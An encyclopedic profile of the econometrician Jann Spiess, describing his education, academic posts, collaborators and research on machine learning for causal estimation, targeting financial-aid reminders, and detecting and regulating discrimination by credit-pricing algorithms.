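# Jann Spiess: career and research on machine learning, fairness and human–AI decisions

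## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Jann Spiess is an econometrician and associate professor of operations, information and technology at Stanford Graduate School of Business. Econometrics is the part of economics that develops methods for measuring things from data, such as how much a year of schooling adds to wages or whether a training programme helps its participants. Much of Spiess's research is about what machine learning, in which computers find patterns in large data sets, can add to that work. The rest deals with algorithms that make decisions about people or advise those who do. He started in mathematics and took a degree in public policy before moving into this research.

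### Prediction, parameter estimation and causal effect

Suppose a job centre runs a training programme and has records of its clients' ages, schooling and past pay. In this research, prediction means guessing an unknown outcome from known characteristics, such as what a given client will earn next year. A good prediction rule guesses accurately for new clients, whose earnings were not used to build it, and how it reaches those guesses matters much less.

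Parameter estimation means measuring a quantity in a model of the world. The centre might want to know how much each extra year of schooling raises wages, and accurate wage predictions don't answer that. People with more schooling also tend to have had higher past pay, so a rule that uses past pay and gives schooling zero weight may predict wages very well, even though zero would be a badly wrong estimate of schooling's effect.

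A causal effect is a parameter that measures the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. In *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, Spiess (2017) gives the example of a worker who would earn $1,190 if offered job training and $1,080 if not, so the effect of the offer is $110. But nobody ever sees both numbers for the same worker. Comparing people who signed up with people who didn't is also unreliable, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the training at random.

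Suppose a coin flip decides whether a worker gets the offer. A simple estimate of the offer's effect is twice the worker's earnings if the offer came and minus twice the earnings if it did not. That gives either $2,380 or −$2,160. The two average to the true effect of $110, so the estimate is unbiased. But its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate strays, is $2,270, about twenty times the effect.

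Prediction can rescue the estimate. Write *d* for the assignment (1 for an offer, 0 for none), *p* for the probability of an offer, *y* for the worker's actual earnings and *ŷ* for a forecast of them made from other people's data. The improved estimate is

(*d* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) × (*y* − *ŷ*).

With a forecast of $1,100, the estimate is $180 if the worker gets an offer and $40 if not. The average is still $110, but the standard error has dropped to $70. A bad forecast would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, provided the forecast was made without using this worker's own earnings or assignment. So a method that is good only at prediction can still help estimate a causal effect, and much of Spiess's econometrics builds on that.

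### From Munich to Harvard

Spiess earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Technical University of Munich in 2010 and a Master of Advanced Study from Cambridge in 2011, through the one-year Part III of the Mathematical Tripos. He concentrated on probability theory and combinatorics. He then went to Harvard, where he earned a Master in Public Policy from the Kennedy School (2013), followed by a master's degree (2015) and a PhD (2018) in economics. The dates come from his Stanford GSB faculty profile, *Jann Spiess*, which also lists study and work in Hangzhou, China, and Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, without dates.

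Spiess's dissertation was *Essays in Semiparametric Econometrics* (2018). In a semiparametric model, the researcher wants to estimate one or a few numbers, such as a treatment effect, and leaves the rest of the model flexible. All three chapters study the other quantities the researcher must estimate to get those numbers, and how handling them well or badly changes the estimates of interest.

The first chapter is an early version of the *Optimal Estimation* article and treats data analysis as a game between two parties. An investigator analyses an experiment and may want to find a large effect, perhaps to publish. A designer, such as a journal or a drug regulator, wants an accurate estimate and sets the rules. If the investigator can choose which background characteristics to adjust for, she can use her knowledge to make the estimate more precise, or she can try different adjustments until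 she gets the result she wants. Requiring everyone to report a plain difference in averages prevents this abuse but also stops investigators from using their knowledge to improve the estimate.

Spiess's answer is to fix the bias, for example at zero, and leave the rest to the investigator. Say she wants her estimate *τ̂* to land near some favourite number *t*, whatever the true effect *τ* may be. As long as the estimate is unbiased, her expected squared miss splits in two:

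E(*τ̂* − *t*)² = E(*τ̂* − *τ*)² + E(*τ* − *t*)².

The investigator cannot change the second term, so even for her own purposes the best she can do is make the first term small, which is exactly what the designer wants. The drawback is that an impartial investigator could sometimes get closer to the truth by accepting a little bias. Spiess acknowledges this, and also that he considers only a single randomised experiment and leaves out the publication policies that may give investigators their preferences. He uses the result to derive a more flexible kind of pre-analysis plan, the document researchers file before seeing their data to set out how they will analyse them.

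The other two chapters are more technical. In the second, Spiess studies shrinkage, which means pulling noisy estimates towards a fixed value. He proves that when a model has at least three control variables, ordinary least squares (the standard way of fitting a line to data) is not the most precise unbiased way to estimate the effect of a treatment that is unrelated to other influences on the outcome. He also shows that with at least four instrumental variables (outside influences that affect the outcome only by shifting who gets treated), another estimator is less biased than the standard one.

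The third chapter, written with the econometrician Alberto Abadie, is about matching, in which researchers pair each treated person with a similar untreated one and then run a regression on the pairs. Abadie and Spiess show that the usual standard errors, which ignore the pairing, are not generally valid when the regression model is wrong, and they offer two easy ways to correct them.

It is not entirely clear who supervised Spiess's dissertation. Harvard's catalogue entry lists no advisers. In a December 2018 draft of the *Optimal Estimation* article, Spiess thanks Sendhil Mullainathan, Abadie, Elie Tamer and Gary Chamberlain "for their guidance", before a longer list of people who gave comments. Economists often thank their dissertation committees this way, but Spiess does not call the four a committee.

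Spiess received two honours in 2018. One was the David A. Wells Prize, the Harvard economics department's annual award for the best dissertation. Harvard Economics (2026), announcing a later winner, described it as a $500 prize for the best publishable work based on original investigation. The other was a place on the Restud Tour. Every May since 1989, *The Review of Economic Studies* has sent a few of the most promising new PhDs in economics and finance to present at European universities, with members of its editorial board in the audience. The Prague institute CERGE-EI hosted one leg, and its programme, *The Review of Economic Studies Tour 2018* (2018), lists seven speakers, of whom only Spiess is under econometrics. He presented the *Optimal Estimation* paper there on 11 May, the date Harvard's repository gives for his dissertation. The paper was published in *Econometrica* eight years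 after its first draft, as *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned* (Spiess, 2025).

### Microsoft and Stanford

Between Harvard and Stanford, Spiess held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research New England, which his Stanford GSB profile omits. Microsoft Research's list of past postdocs, *Postdoctoral researchers*, gives 2018 as his year of arrival and Stanford GSB as his next employer. These posts last one or two years and carry no corporate duties. The economists who hold them take part in the lab's seminars and can ask to use company data, such as data on advertising auctions or Xbox use.

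Spiess's stay at Microsoft was short. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) still listed him there in a revision dated 9 May 2019. Stanford GSB introduced him as a new assistant professor on 2 October 2019 (*New Faculty and Electives Introduced for the 2019–2020 Academic Year*, 2019). He most likely moved between those two dates.

He had become an associate professor by May 2025. He is also an associate professor of economics by courtesy, a secondary appointment in the School of Humanities and Sciences, and a center fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). SIEPR's page *Jann Spiess* still lists him as an assistant professor and faculty fellow. The page of the same name at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists him under the governance and regulation of AI in financial services.

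Spiess (2023) partly connected his work on econometrics and AI in a pair of lectures in May 2023, *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences*. Both lectures use a principal–agent model, in which one party sets rules for another whose aims differ from its own. In the first, the agent is a researcher analysing an experiment, much as in his dissertation. The second is about explaining and regulating AI.

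Two years later, Spiess discussed AI and policy in *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025), an article on the business school's website. He said that AI's promise to improve decisions, and through them outcomes, had "led to new questions", including how to design an algorithm for public or social policy. He pointed out that advertisers already target their ads and wondered whether social programmes could do the same. One of his examples was where to place tutors when school districts are short of money.

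### Collaborators

Nearly all of Spiess's work since his dissertation has co-authors. The table lists the main ones in the order they first wrote with him. Most of the dates come from *Jann Spiess*, his entry in RePEc, a large index of economics papers.

| Collaborator | Field and institution | First joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sendhil Mullainathan | Behavioural economics and machine learning; University of Chicago Booth School of Business in 2019 | November 2016, on testing experiments for effects on many outcomes |
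| Jens Ludwig | Economics of crime and social policy; University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy in 2019 | The same paper |
| Talia Gillis | Law; Columbia Law School | March 2019, in *The University of Chicago Law Review* |
| Guido Imbens | Econometrics; Stanford | January 2021, with Lea Bottmer and Merrill Warnick, on synthetic control |
| Laura Blattner | Finance; joined Stanford GSB in 2018 | October 2021, with Scott Nelson, on regulating algorithmic decisions |
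| Bryce McLaughlin | Human–AI decisions; Stanford PhD 2024, then the Wharton Healthcare Analytics Lab | October 2021, with Gillis, on the fairness of machine-assisted decisions |
| Susan Athey | Economics; Stanford GSB | October 2023, with Niall Keleher, on student financial aid |

Mullainathan is the earliest of these collaborators and heads the list of people Spiess thanks for guidance. Their article on machine learning as a tool for economists appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2017, while Spiess was still a doctoral student. Spiess's connection with Blattner began earlier than the table shows. Stanford GSB (2018) announced her appointment a year before his, and he thanked her for comments in the December 2018 draft.

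Imbens and Joshua Angrist, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, disagree about how useful machine learning is to economists, a question that bears directly on Spiess's work. In Marginal Revolution University's filmed debate *How Will Machine Learning Impact Economics?*, Imbens is hopeful that machine learning can estimate causal effects for individual people in large data sets, and he complains that econometrics journals have been too rigid to take in its insights. Angrist says he has not yet seen machine learning make a difference to his own work.

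Spiess is also one of dozens of authors, Ludwig and Mullainathan among them, on two "megastudies", experiments that test many interventions side by side on one very large group of people. One appeared in *Nature* in 2021. The other, in 2022, tested messages encouraging vaccination at pharmacies on 680,000 people. Two co-authors from those projects, Rahul Ladhania and Lyle Ungar, later wrote with Spiess and Wenbo Wu about how to choose among many possible treatments for each person.

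Spiess had already worked on a simpler version of that problem with Vasilis Syrgkanis of Microsoft Research in *Evidence-Based Policy Learning* (Spiess and Syrgkanis, 2021). A drug maker often has to prove a benefit statistically before it may treat anyone. In their illustration, the treatment harms one group on average, helps a second a lot but erratically, and helps a third a little but reliably. A standard algorithm would often pick the second and third groups, while theirs picks only the third, where the evidence will be strongest. That leaves the second group without a treatment that would help it on average. Spiess and Syrgkanis take the requirement for statistical proof as given and do not defend it.

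Spiess's paper with Athey and Keleher is about which students to nudge to renew their financial aid, and its subtitle contrasts "causal" with "predictive" targeting. In predictive targeting, a college sends reminders to the students who are likely to miss the renewal deadline, while in causal targeting it sends them to the students it estimates would act on a reminder. These groups may differ, because a student who is nearly certain to miss the deadline may also ignore the reminder.

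## Bringing machine learning into econometrics

In *Machine Learning* (2017), Mullainathan and Spiess start from the difference between prediction and parameter estimation. They explain that the new algorithms make predictions, while most of econometrics estimates parameters, so economists who want to use the algorithms should look for tasks that require prediction. Some of these tasks involve new kinds of data, such as satellite images that show economic activity. Others are part of older problems, such as forecasting earnings to estimate the effect of job training more precisely.

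### Predicting house prices

A regression tree can predict a home's value using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the home has more than one bathroom. Each series of answers ends at a "leaf", and the prediction is the average value of the known homes at that leaf. A tree with enough questions can give every known home its own leaf and match every value exactly. It will then predict badly for new homes, a problem called overfitting, because each prediction is based on a single home and reflects that home's peculiarities.

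Regularization means limiting how complex the prediction rule can get, for instance by capping the number of questions in a row (the tree's depth). A shallower tree fits the known homes less well, but each leaf averages over more of them and the quirks tend to cancel. If the tree is too shallow, though, it misses real patterns. Mullainathan and Spiess let the data settle the right depth, a step known as tuning:

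1. Split the training data at random into eight parts.
2. For each candidate depth, fit a tree on seven parts and predict the values in the eighth. Rotate until every home has a prediction from a tree built without it.
3. Pick the depth with the smallest average squared error.
4. Fit a tree of that depth on all the training data.

The finished rule is then tested on a hold-out sample not used in any of these steps. The error from step 3 is not a reliable substitute, because selecting the lowest of many errors biases it downward, while fitting the trees on less data biases it upward.

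For their example, Mullainathan and Spiess took 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They used 10,000 for training and held out the other 41,808. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables, plus twelve markers for missing answers. The table gives each method's R², the share of the variation in that logarithm it accounts for.

| Method | Training sample | Hold-out sample |
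|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 47.3% | 41.7% |
| Regression tree, tuned by depth | 39.6% | 34.5% |
| LASSO | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| Boosted trees (small trees added one after another) | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 85.1% | 45.5% |
| Ensemble (a weighted mix of methods) | 80.4% | 45.9% |

The random forest's fit fell from 85.1% on known data to 45.5% on new homes, which shows that the first figure is a poor guide to the second. On new homes, the forest beat least squares by a modest margin of about four percentage points, while a single tree did worse than least squares. The gains also varied with home value. In the middle fifth of homes by value, the forest's squared error was 27% lower than least squares', but every method did badly on the cheapest fifth, which accounted for about two thirds of the forest's total error.

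### Why LASSO's choices are unstable

LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It picks the coefficients *b* that minimise

½ × (average squared error) + *λ* × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …),

where a larger *λ* means a simpler model. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so LASSO returns a short list of variables. It is tempting to read that list as the things that determine house prices.

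Mullainathan and Spiess split all 51,808 homes into ten random parts and ran LASSO on each to show why nobody should draw conclusions from which variables it selects. They fixed the penalty parameter *λ* beforehand so that differences between the parts could not come from tuning. The selected variables still changed from one part to the next, even though all ten parts came from the same survey.

Suppose, for example, that floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.98, and that all variables are on the same scale. In one subsample, floor area has a correlation of 0.51 with value and rooms 0.50. With *λ* at 0.2, LASSO gives floor area a coefficient of 0.31 and drops rooms entirely. In another subsample the two correlations are swapped, and LASSO keeps rooms and drops floor area. The predictions barely change, since the two variables are nearly interchangeable, but someone reading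 the coefficients would draw opposite conclusions about what buyers pay for. In a passage reprinted in Macrosynergy's *Financial econometrics and machine learning*, Mullainathan and Spiess write that the choice between such models "can effectively come down to the flip of a coin".

Selecting the same variables every time would not solve the problem either. When LASSO drops the number of rooms, the coefficient on floor area absorbs part of that variable's contribution, so it no longer measures the effect of floor area alone. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. It usually comes from a variable the researcher could not observe, but here the algorithm dropped one that was in the data.

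### Testing whether an experiment did anything

Experiments often measure far more outcomes than anyone analyses, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty outcomes each one has to pass at 0.25%. Researchers therefore tend to pick a few outcomes in advance, and they can pick the wrong ones. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment for which Congress set aside $102 million in 1992. Congress asked for a report on housing, employment and education, plus "any other information" the housing secretary thought appropriate. Some of the most important effects fell under that last heading, including less trauma and anxiety as families moved to safer places.

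They train an algorithm to guess from the outcomes whether each person was treated, and check whether it beats chance on people held out from the training. If the treatment had no effect, the outcomes contain no information about who received it, so the algorithm should do no better than chance.

This can pick up effects that a comparison of averages would miss. For example, a treatment might stop high blood pressure from causing heart attacks without changing blood pressure. The clearest sign of this effect would be people with high blood pressure and no heart attacks, a combination that an algorithm can find without anyone specifying it in advance.

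Suppose the algorithm has learned this pattern from the training data, and the hold-out sample contains six people, three of them treated. It gives the treated people probabilities of treatment of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the untreated people 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average squared error of 0.083. The test then keeps these probabilities fixed and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to label three of six people as treated, and the true labelling gives the lowest error. The next lowest, 0.15, comes from swapping the labels of the people at 0.6 and 0.4. If the treatment had done nothing, all 20 labellings would have been equally likely, so a result this good had a 1 in 20 chance, which gives a p-value of 0.05. With larger samples, researchers use many random shuffles instead of listing every labelling.

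This reasoning holds for any algorithm, however opaque. A poor algorithm makes the test less likely to detect an effect but does not produce extra false positives.

Ludwig and colleagues compared their prediction test with a standard test of averages in simulations with 100 people and two outcomes. When the treatment left the averages alone but made the outcomes 50% more spread out, the prediction test detected an effect 42.4% of the time and the standard test 5.5%, about what chance would give. When the treatment only shifted the averages slightly, the standard test detected an effect more often (25.1% against 20.0%). These figures are preliminary and come from 439 simulated data sets, but they fit what one would expect from a more flexible test, which is slightly worse at detecting simple shifts in averages and better at detecting other changes.

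The test's weakness is that its results are hard to interpret. A low p-value indicates that something changed but not what, and inspecting the algorithm is no more informative here than inspecting LASSO's coefficients was for house prices. Ludwig and colleagues call this an open challenge. As one partial answer, they suggest using a decision tree to divide the outcomes into a few describable groups, then counting the treated and untreated people in each group in held-out data.

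### What a researcher may leave open

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess then applied machine learning to pre-analysis plans, in which researchers have to specify which measures they will use and what they will adjust for. A hypothesis such as "the programme improves health" leaves those choices open. In *Augmenting Pre-Analysis Plans with Machine Learning* (2019), they propose that researchers fix the parts on which they have a definite view and let an algorithm estimate the rest. For example, a researcher might commit to testing blood pressure in a particular way and use an algorithm to search the other health measures for effects. The plan would still have to name the algorithm, because otherwise researchers could hunt for results by trying one algorithm after another.

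They describe the result as a "cheap lunch" because adding machine learning reduces statistical power by only a limited amount at worst, and the possible gain is substantial. For example, suppose a researcher tests her main hypothesis at the 4% level instead of 5% and gives the remaining 1% to the algorithm's search. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%. If her main test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect before, it now has about a 77% chance.

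In *Optimal Estimation*, Spiess studies how much freedom such a plan can safely allow. The article's rule is to fix the bias, for example at zero, and leave the rest to the researcher. Spiess shows that this restriction can be optimal in a worst-case sense, which matters because a journal or regulator usually doesn't know what a given researcher is hoping to find.

"Be unbiased" is hard to enforce, since nobody can see bias in a single estimate. Spiess therefore also works out what unbiased estimates have to look like. When a coin flip with known probability *p* decides each person's treatment, every unbiased estimate of the average effect can take the form

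*τ̂* = average over all participants *i* of (*dᵢ* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) × (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*),

where the forecast *ŷᵢ* uses only the other participants' data. This is the formula from the job-training example, applied to everyone in turn. The researcher can build the forecast however she likes, with machine learning or with her own knowledge of the subject, as long as she keeps each person's own data out of it. That is something a plan can specify and an outsider can check.

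The job-training example, where the true effect was $110, also shows what goes wrong if the researcher picks her forecast after seeing what happened. If the worker got the offer and earned $1,190, she forecasts $1,000 and reports an effect of $380. If the worker got no offer and earned $1,080, she forecasts $1,200 and reports $240. On average she reports $310, nearly three times the true effect, and both forecasts would have looked reasonable to a reader.

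Spiess's widely used paper with Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel, *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021; published 2024), also relies on predicting what would have happened without treatment. It deals with events that reach different people at different times. The method fits a model to the untreated observations only, uses it to predict what treated people's outcomes would otherwise have been, and averages the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes. Applied to US tax rebates, it suggests that households spent 8 to 11 percent of the money in the first quarter, about half the benchmark estimates.

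### Whom to remind about financial aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a financial-aid experiment with more than 53,000 students, in which prediction and causal estimation led to conflicting recommendations. American students must renew their federal aid applications every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science non-profit, sent randomly chosen community-college students extra emails and texts before the priority deadline of 30 June. One text said that many people finish in 30 minutes or less. Other students got only the college's usual emails.

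The reminders worked well on average. In 2017, with 25,167 students at three colleges, they raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, the share rose from 38% to 50%. (The two samples add up to more than 53,000, presumably because some students were in both.)

Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only some of them. They estimated the effect of a reminder on each student with a causal forest, a variant of the random forest whose trees split people into groups with different treatment effects rather than different outcomes. To estimate the effect for a given student, the forest compares reminded and unreminded students who most often land in the same groups as that student across its 3,000 trees.

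The estimates were noisy. Athey and colleagues checked them on students left out of the fitting, using a measure on which 1 would mean that the forest had estimated the size of the differences correctly and 0 that it had detected none. The scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.79, so the forest had detected real differences but overestimated their size. Much of the variation in students' responses depended on whether they were still enrolled when the reminders went out. Students who had dropped out still responded, but less.

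For 2017, they compared several rules for choosing which half of the students to remind. They didn't need a new experiment, because reminders had been assigned at random. They could evaluate any rule by looking at the students it would have picked who had received reminders and the students it would have passed over who hadn't.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
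|---|---|
| Students least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Students with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Many organisations would use the rule in the top row. It sends help to the people who seem to need it most and requires only past records, not an experiment. Here it did worse than choosing students at random. Eva Ascarza had found something similar in 2018 for companies that target the customers most likely to leave. Athey and colleagues think the likely reason is that a text message is a weak nudge, which works on students who were close to filing anyway but does little for those who were far from it.

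Reminding the students predicted to be *most* likely to file, however, worked well, and it even beat the causal forest when the college could remind a large share of students. Both rules might have seemed sensible beforehand, so the college would have needed the experiment to know which one to use.

The simpler model in the bottom row combines the two approaches. It predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is fairly easy, and then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 1.35. A student with a 5% chance of filing goes up to 6.6%, one with a 50% chance to 57.4%, and one with a 90% chance to 92.4%. The model therefore gives priority to students whose chances of filing are near the middle. Noise affects this model less than the causal forest because it estimates only one treatment effect instead of thousands.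 But in simulations where effects varied much more between students, the causal forest did best.

Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was large enough to measure an average effect but not designed to measure differences between students, and that ideas42 and the university had chosen messages meant to work for everybody. Reminders are cheap, and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone from filing, so a college could send them to all its students. The main benefit of targeting would be fewer pointless messages. Targeting matters more when a treatment is expensive or when different treatments suit different people.

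The most efficient rule also raises a question of fairness, because it passes over the students least likely to file, whom a college may care about most. Athey and colleagues leave a full treatment to later work but suggest two responses. A college could give those students' outcomes extra weight when choosing whom to remind, or use the estimates to see whom the reminders fail to reach and design something better for them.

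## Discrimination by algorithms and how to regulate it

A lender that uses predictions to price loans can do much more harm than a college that uses similar predictions and leaves a student off its reminder list. American law limits how lenders may treat people of different races or sexes. In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and Spiess ask how well those limits work when an algorithm sets the price.

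### What the law forbids

Disparate treatment means taking a protected characteristic, such as race or gender, into account in a decision. A lender commits it by adding half a percentage point to the interest rate of every Black applicant. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but hurts one group more than another. Charging more to anyone who has never had a loan from a mainstream bank may cause disparate impact if Black applicants are less likely to have had one.

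Disparate impact is not always illegal. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe the three steps of a case. The plaintiff shows that a practice hurts a protected group disproportionately. The lender replies that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would reasonably meet the same need with less harm.

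The two most relevant federal laws are the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which applies to credit of all kinds. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. As of 2023 it had not ruled on such claims under the ECOA, although regulators and lower courts had accepted them for decades. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the ECOA would no longer cover disparate impact. Neither step changed the ban on disparate treatment, which causes most of the legal problems for the remedies below.

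Both doctrines developed around human decisions. In a series of cases from around 2008, borrowers sued mortgage lenders whose brokers could add interest and fees to a base rate. Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more, but nobody could reconstruct why a broker had charged each customer a particular price, so the plaintiffs challenged the policy of giving brokers discretion. With an algorithm, a lender can prove that race was not among the inputs, and anyone with access can rerun the pricing rule. Gillis and Spiess argue that the proof about inputs is less useful than it seems, and that the ability to rerun the rule is more useful.

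### Deleting race from the data

Gillis and Spiess built a simulation from mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The records show who got a loan but not who repaid it, so they simulated the defaults in a way that gave race no effect of its own. They then trained a random forest on 2,000 simulated applicants, with about fifty variables each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 others.

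The forest's predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants when it could use race, and much of the difference remained when it couldn't. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it, because the remaining variables together still carried a lot of information about race. The size of these gaps means little, since the defaults are invented. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, had already warned about algorithms that learn from biased human choices. The simulation shows that disparities can also remain after race is removed even when past decisions were unbiased.

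Deleting race can also make a disparity worse. Suppose a credit score leaves out loans from finance companies, which minority borrowers use more often. Among people with low scores, 20% of white applicants and 10% of minority applicants would default, because many of the minority applicants have repaid loans that the score doesn't include. If there are equal numbers of both, a lender that doesn't know applicants' race will predict a 15% default rate for everyone and overcharge the minority applicants. A lender that uses race can predict 10% for them.

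The obvious legal objection is that using race this way is disparate treatment. The ECOA regulation that Gillis and Spiess cite bars lenders from considering race "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", with few exceptions. A lender could thus reduce its disparate impact only by risking a disparate-treatment claim. Gillis and Spiess point out this conflict but do not say which doctrine should prevail.

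### Testing prices before anyone pays them

Courts have asked plaintiffs to identify the specific policy that caused a disparity. For an algorithm, singling out one variable may not identify the cause. LASSO chose different variables from sample to sample, as it did with house prices, while its predictions for each group stayed much the same. If a court blamed one variable, a rule fitted to a new sample might leave it out and still produce the same disparity.

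Gillis and Spiess prefer to examine the prices a lender's rule produces. They propose a "discrimination stress test", named after the tests in which banks report how they would fare in a hypothetical recession. Before a lender starts using a pricing rule, the regulator would run it on a set of applicants the regulator has chosen and compare the prices for different groups. Using the same applicants for every lender would let the regulator compare lenders. The regulator's data would include race, so the test would work even for lenders that don't collect it. The regulator would keep the data secret so that nobody could tune a rule to pass.

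The results of a discrimination test depend heavily on which applicants are used. In the simulation, the same random forest gave similar predictions for all groups in the more rural areas around Boston but quite different ones in urban Suffolk County. A regulator might reasonably test on the communities a lender serves, or on a population where race and other characteristics are closely linked, and get different results.

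Deciding whom to compare is a harder problem. The legal question is whether "similarly situated" people got different prices. If that means people with the same income, credit score and job tenure, any disparity that comes from those three things doesn't count. If it means people who match on everything that predicts default, every lender passes. Gillis and Spiess say that lawmakers and regulators have to decide which comparison to use and how large a gap to tolerate. Until they do, the stress test has no pass mark. It also can't detect redlining, where a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods altogether, because the applicants in the test are hypothetical.

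### Auditing a model that nobody can read

To carry out a stress test, a regulator must be able to run the whole model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers a regulator who sees much less, either because the lender guards its model as a trade secret or because the model has too many parameters to describe. The paper works out when it would be a mistake to ban such black-box models, as some people propose, and make lenders use rules that anyone can read.

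In the model, the lender wants only accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator wants accuracy too but dislikes disparities, so it tries to minimise

average squared error + *λ* × (average majority score − average minority score),

where *λ* is the weight it puts on the gap. All it sees of the lender's model is a short explanation, namely a linear regression of the scores on a few variables. It can tell the lender what the coefficients in that regression must be. The lender then chooses the most accurate model that satisfies the requirement.

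Suppose repayment depends on two unrelated things, late payments and a thin credit file, and thin files are more common among minority applicants. The lender's best model takes off 20 points for late payments and 10 for a thin file. The regulator agrees about late payments but would take off only 4 points for a thin file. It can follow only one variable, which leaves it three options:

| Policy | Points off for a thin file | Distance from the regulator's 4 |
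|---|---|---|
| Ban complex models and allow only late payments | 0 | 4 |
| Allow both variables and audit late payments | 10 | 6 |
| Allow both variables and audit thin files | 4 | 0 |

Most explanation tools are designed to capture as much of a model's behaviour as possible. Here they would focus on late payments because that variable has the larger effect, even though the two sides already agree about it. A targeted audit examines the variable they disagree about.

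The ban beats the general audit in this example because the disagreement is large. If the regulator wanted 8 points off instead of 4, the general audit would miss by 2 and the ban by 8. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove more generally that auditing a complex model beats a ban whenever the audited variables capture the disagreement between the two sides better than a simple model can reproduce the regulator's ideal scores. When the disagreement is about group disparities, the best variables to audit are those that predict group membership, even if they predict default poorly.

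They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, keeping a fifth of the files for evaluation. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression on five. Each audit also covered five variables. None of the scores used race or ethnicity directly. To measure disparities, the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. The table shows both gaps in percentage points, assuming the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

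| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

With either audit, the complex model was more accurate and more equal than the simple one. The general audit covered mostly records of late payment and debt collection, while the targeted audit added signs of access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. The targeted audit nearly closed the gap in approvals, but average scores still differed by four points, which would matter if the lender also used them to set interest rates.

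In a second exercise, the regulator worried about recessions instead of disparities, and targeting the audit made little difference. The squared error in a bad economy fell from 0.1778 without an audit to 0.1564 with the general audit and 0.1555 with the targeted one. Both audits covered signs of credit risk, so they had similar effects.

The simple model is a rather weak baseline. A regression on a commercial credit score alone had a squared error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted audit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a commercial score is itself built from many pieces of information and the paper doesn't report its approval gap. Still, it suggests that a lender could do better with a short formula than the simple model does with five raw variables.

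A more basic objection is that the regulator in this model knows as much about the applicants as the lender does, so it can work out which coefficients to demand. A real regulator, knowing less, would sometimes demand the wrong ones. It could also fine lenders for bad results, but Blattner, Nelson and Spiess point out that such fines come late and may punish bad luck as well as bad choices.

### Explanation tools on the market

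Lenders can already buy software that vendors say can explain their models. FinRegLab (2022), a non-profit research organisation, announced a study of these tools with Blattner and Spiess in April 2022. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the updated version of that study, covers products from seven companies and several open-source tools. Funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

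The researchers gave the companies identical credit models, built from the records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. One task was to identify the variables behind the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. To check the answers, they evened out those variables across the groups and measured how far the disparity fell. Some tools did well, but others did no better than picking variables at random, and no tool was best at every task.

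Correctly identifying the variables that contributed most to the disparity did little to help remove it. Lenders have traditionally dealt with disparate impact by dropping or altering such variables. But when Blattner and colleagues dropped the few variables that the companies recommended removing, fairness did not improve significantly and accuracy fell significantly. This fits the Boston simulation, where the remaining variables could largely substitute for the deleted ones. Automated methods that optimized for both accuracy and equality from the start did better. They produced a range of models, so a lender could choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity.

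More complex models were generally both more accurate and more equal across groups than simpler ones, so a lender moving from a simple model to a complex one may not have to choose between accuracy and equality. Among the complex models, however, there was a trade-off between the two, and the ranking of models also depended on the measure of disparity.

The tools did worst at giving rejected applicants useful advice. The companies had to suggest a small set of changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each person approved within a year. On average, the suggestions would have worked for 80% of applicants under a logistic regression, but for 36% and 27% under the two complex models. One tool reached 98% on boosted trees, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. Some of these applicants were probably too far from approval for any short list to help.

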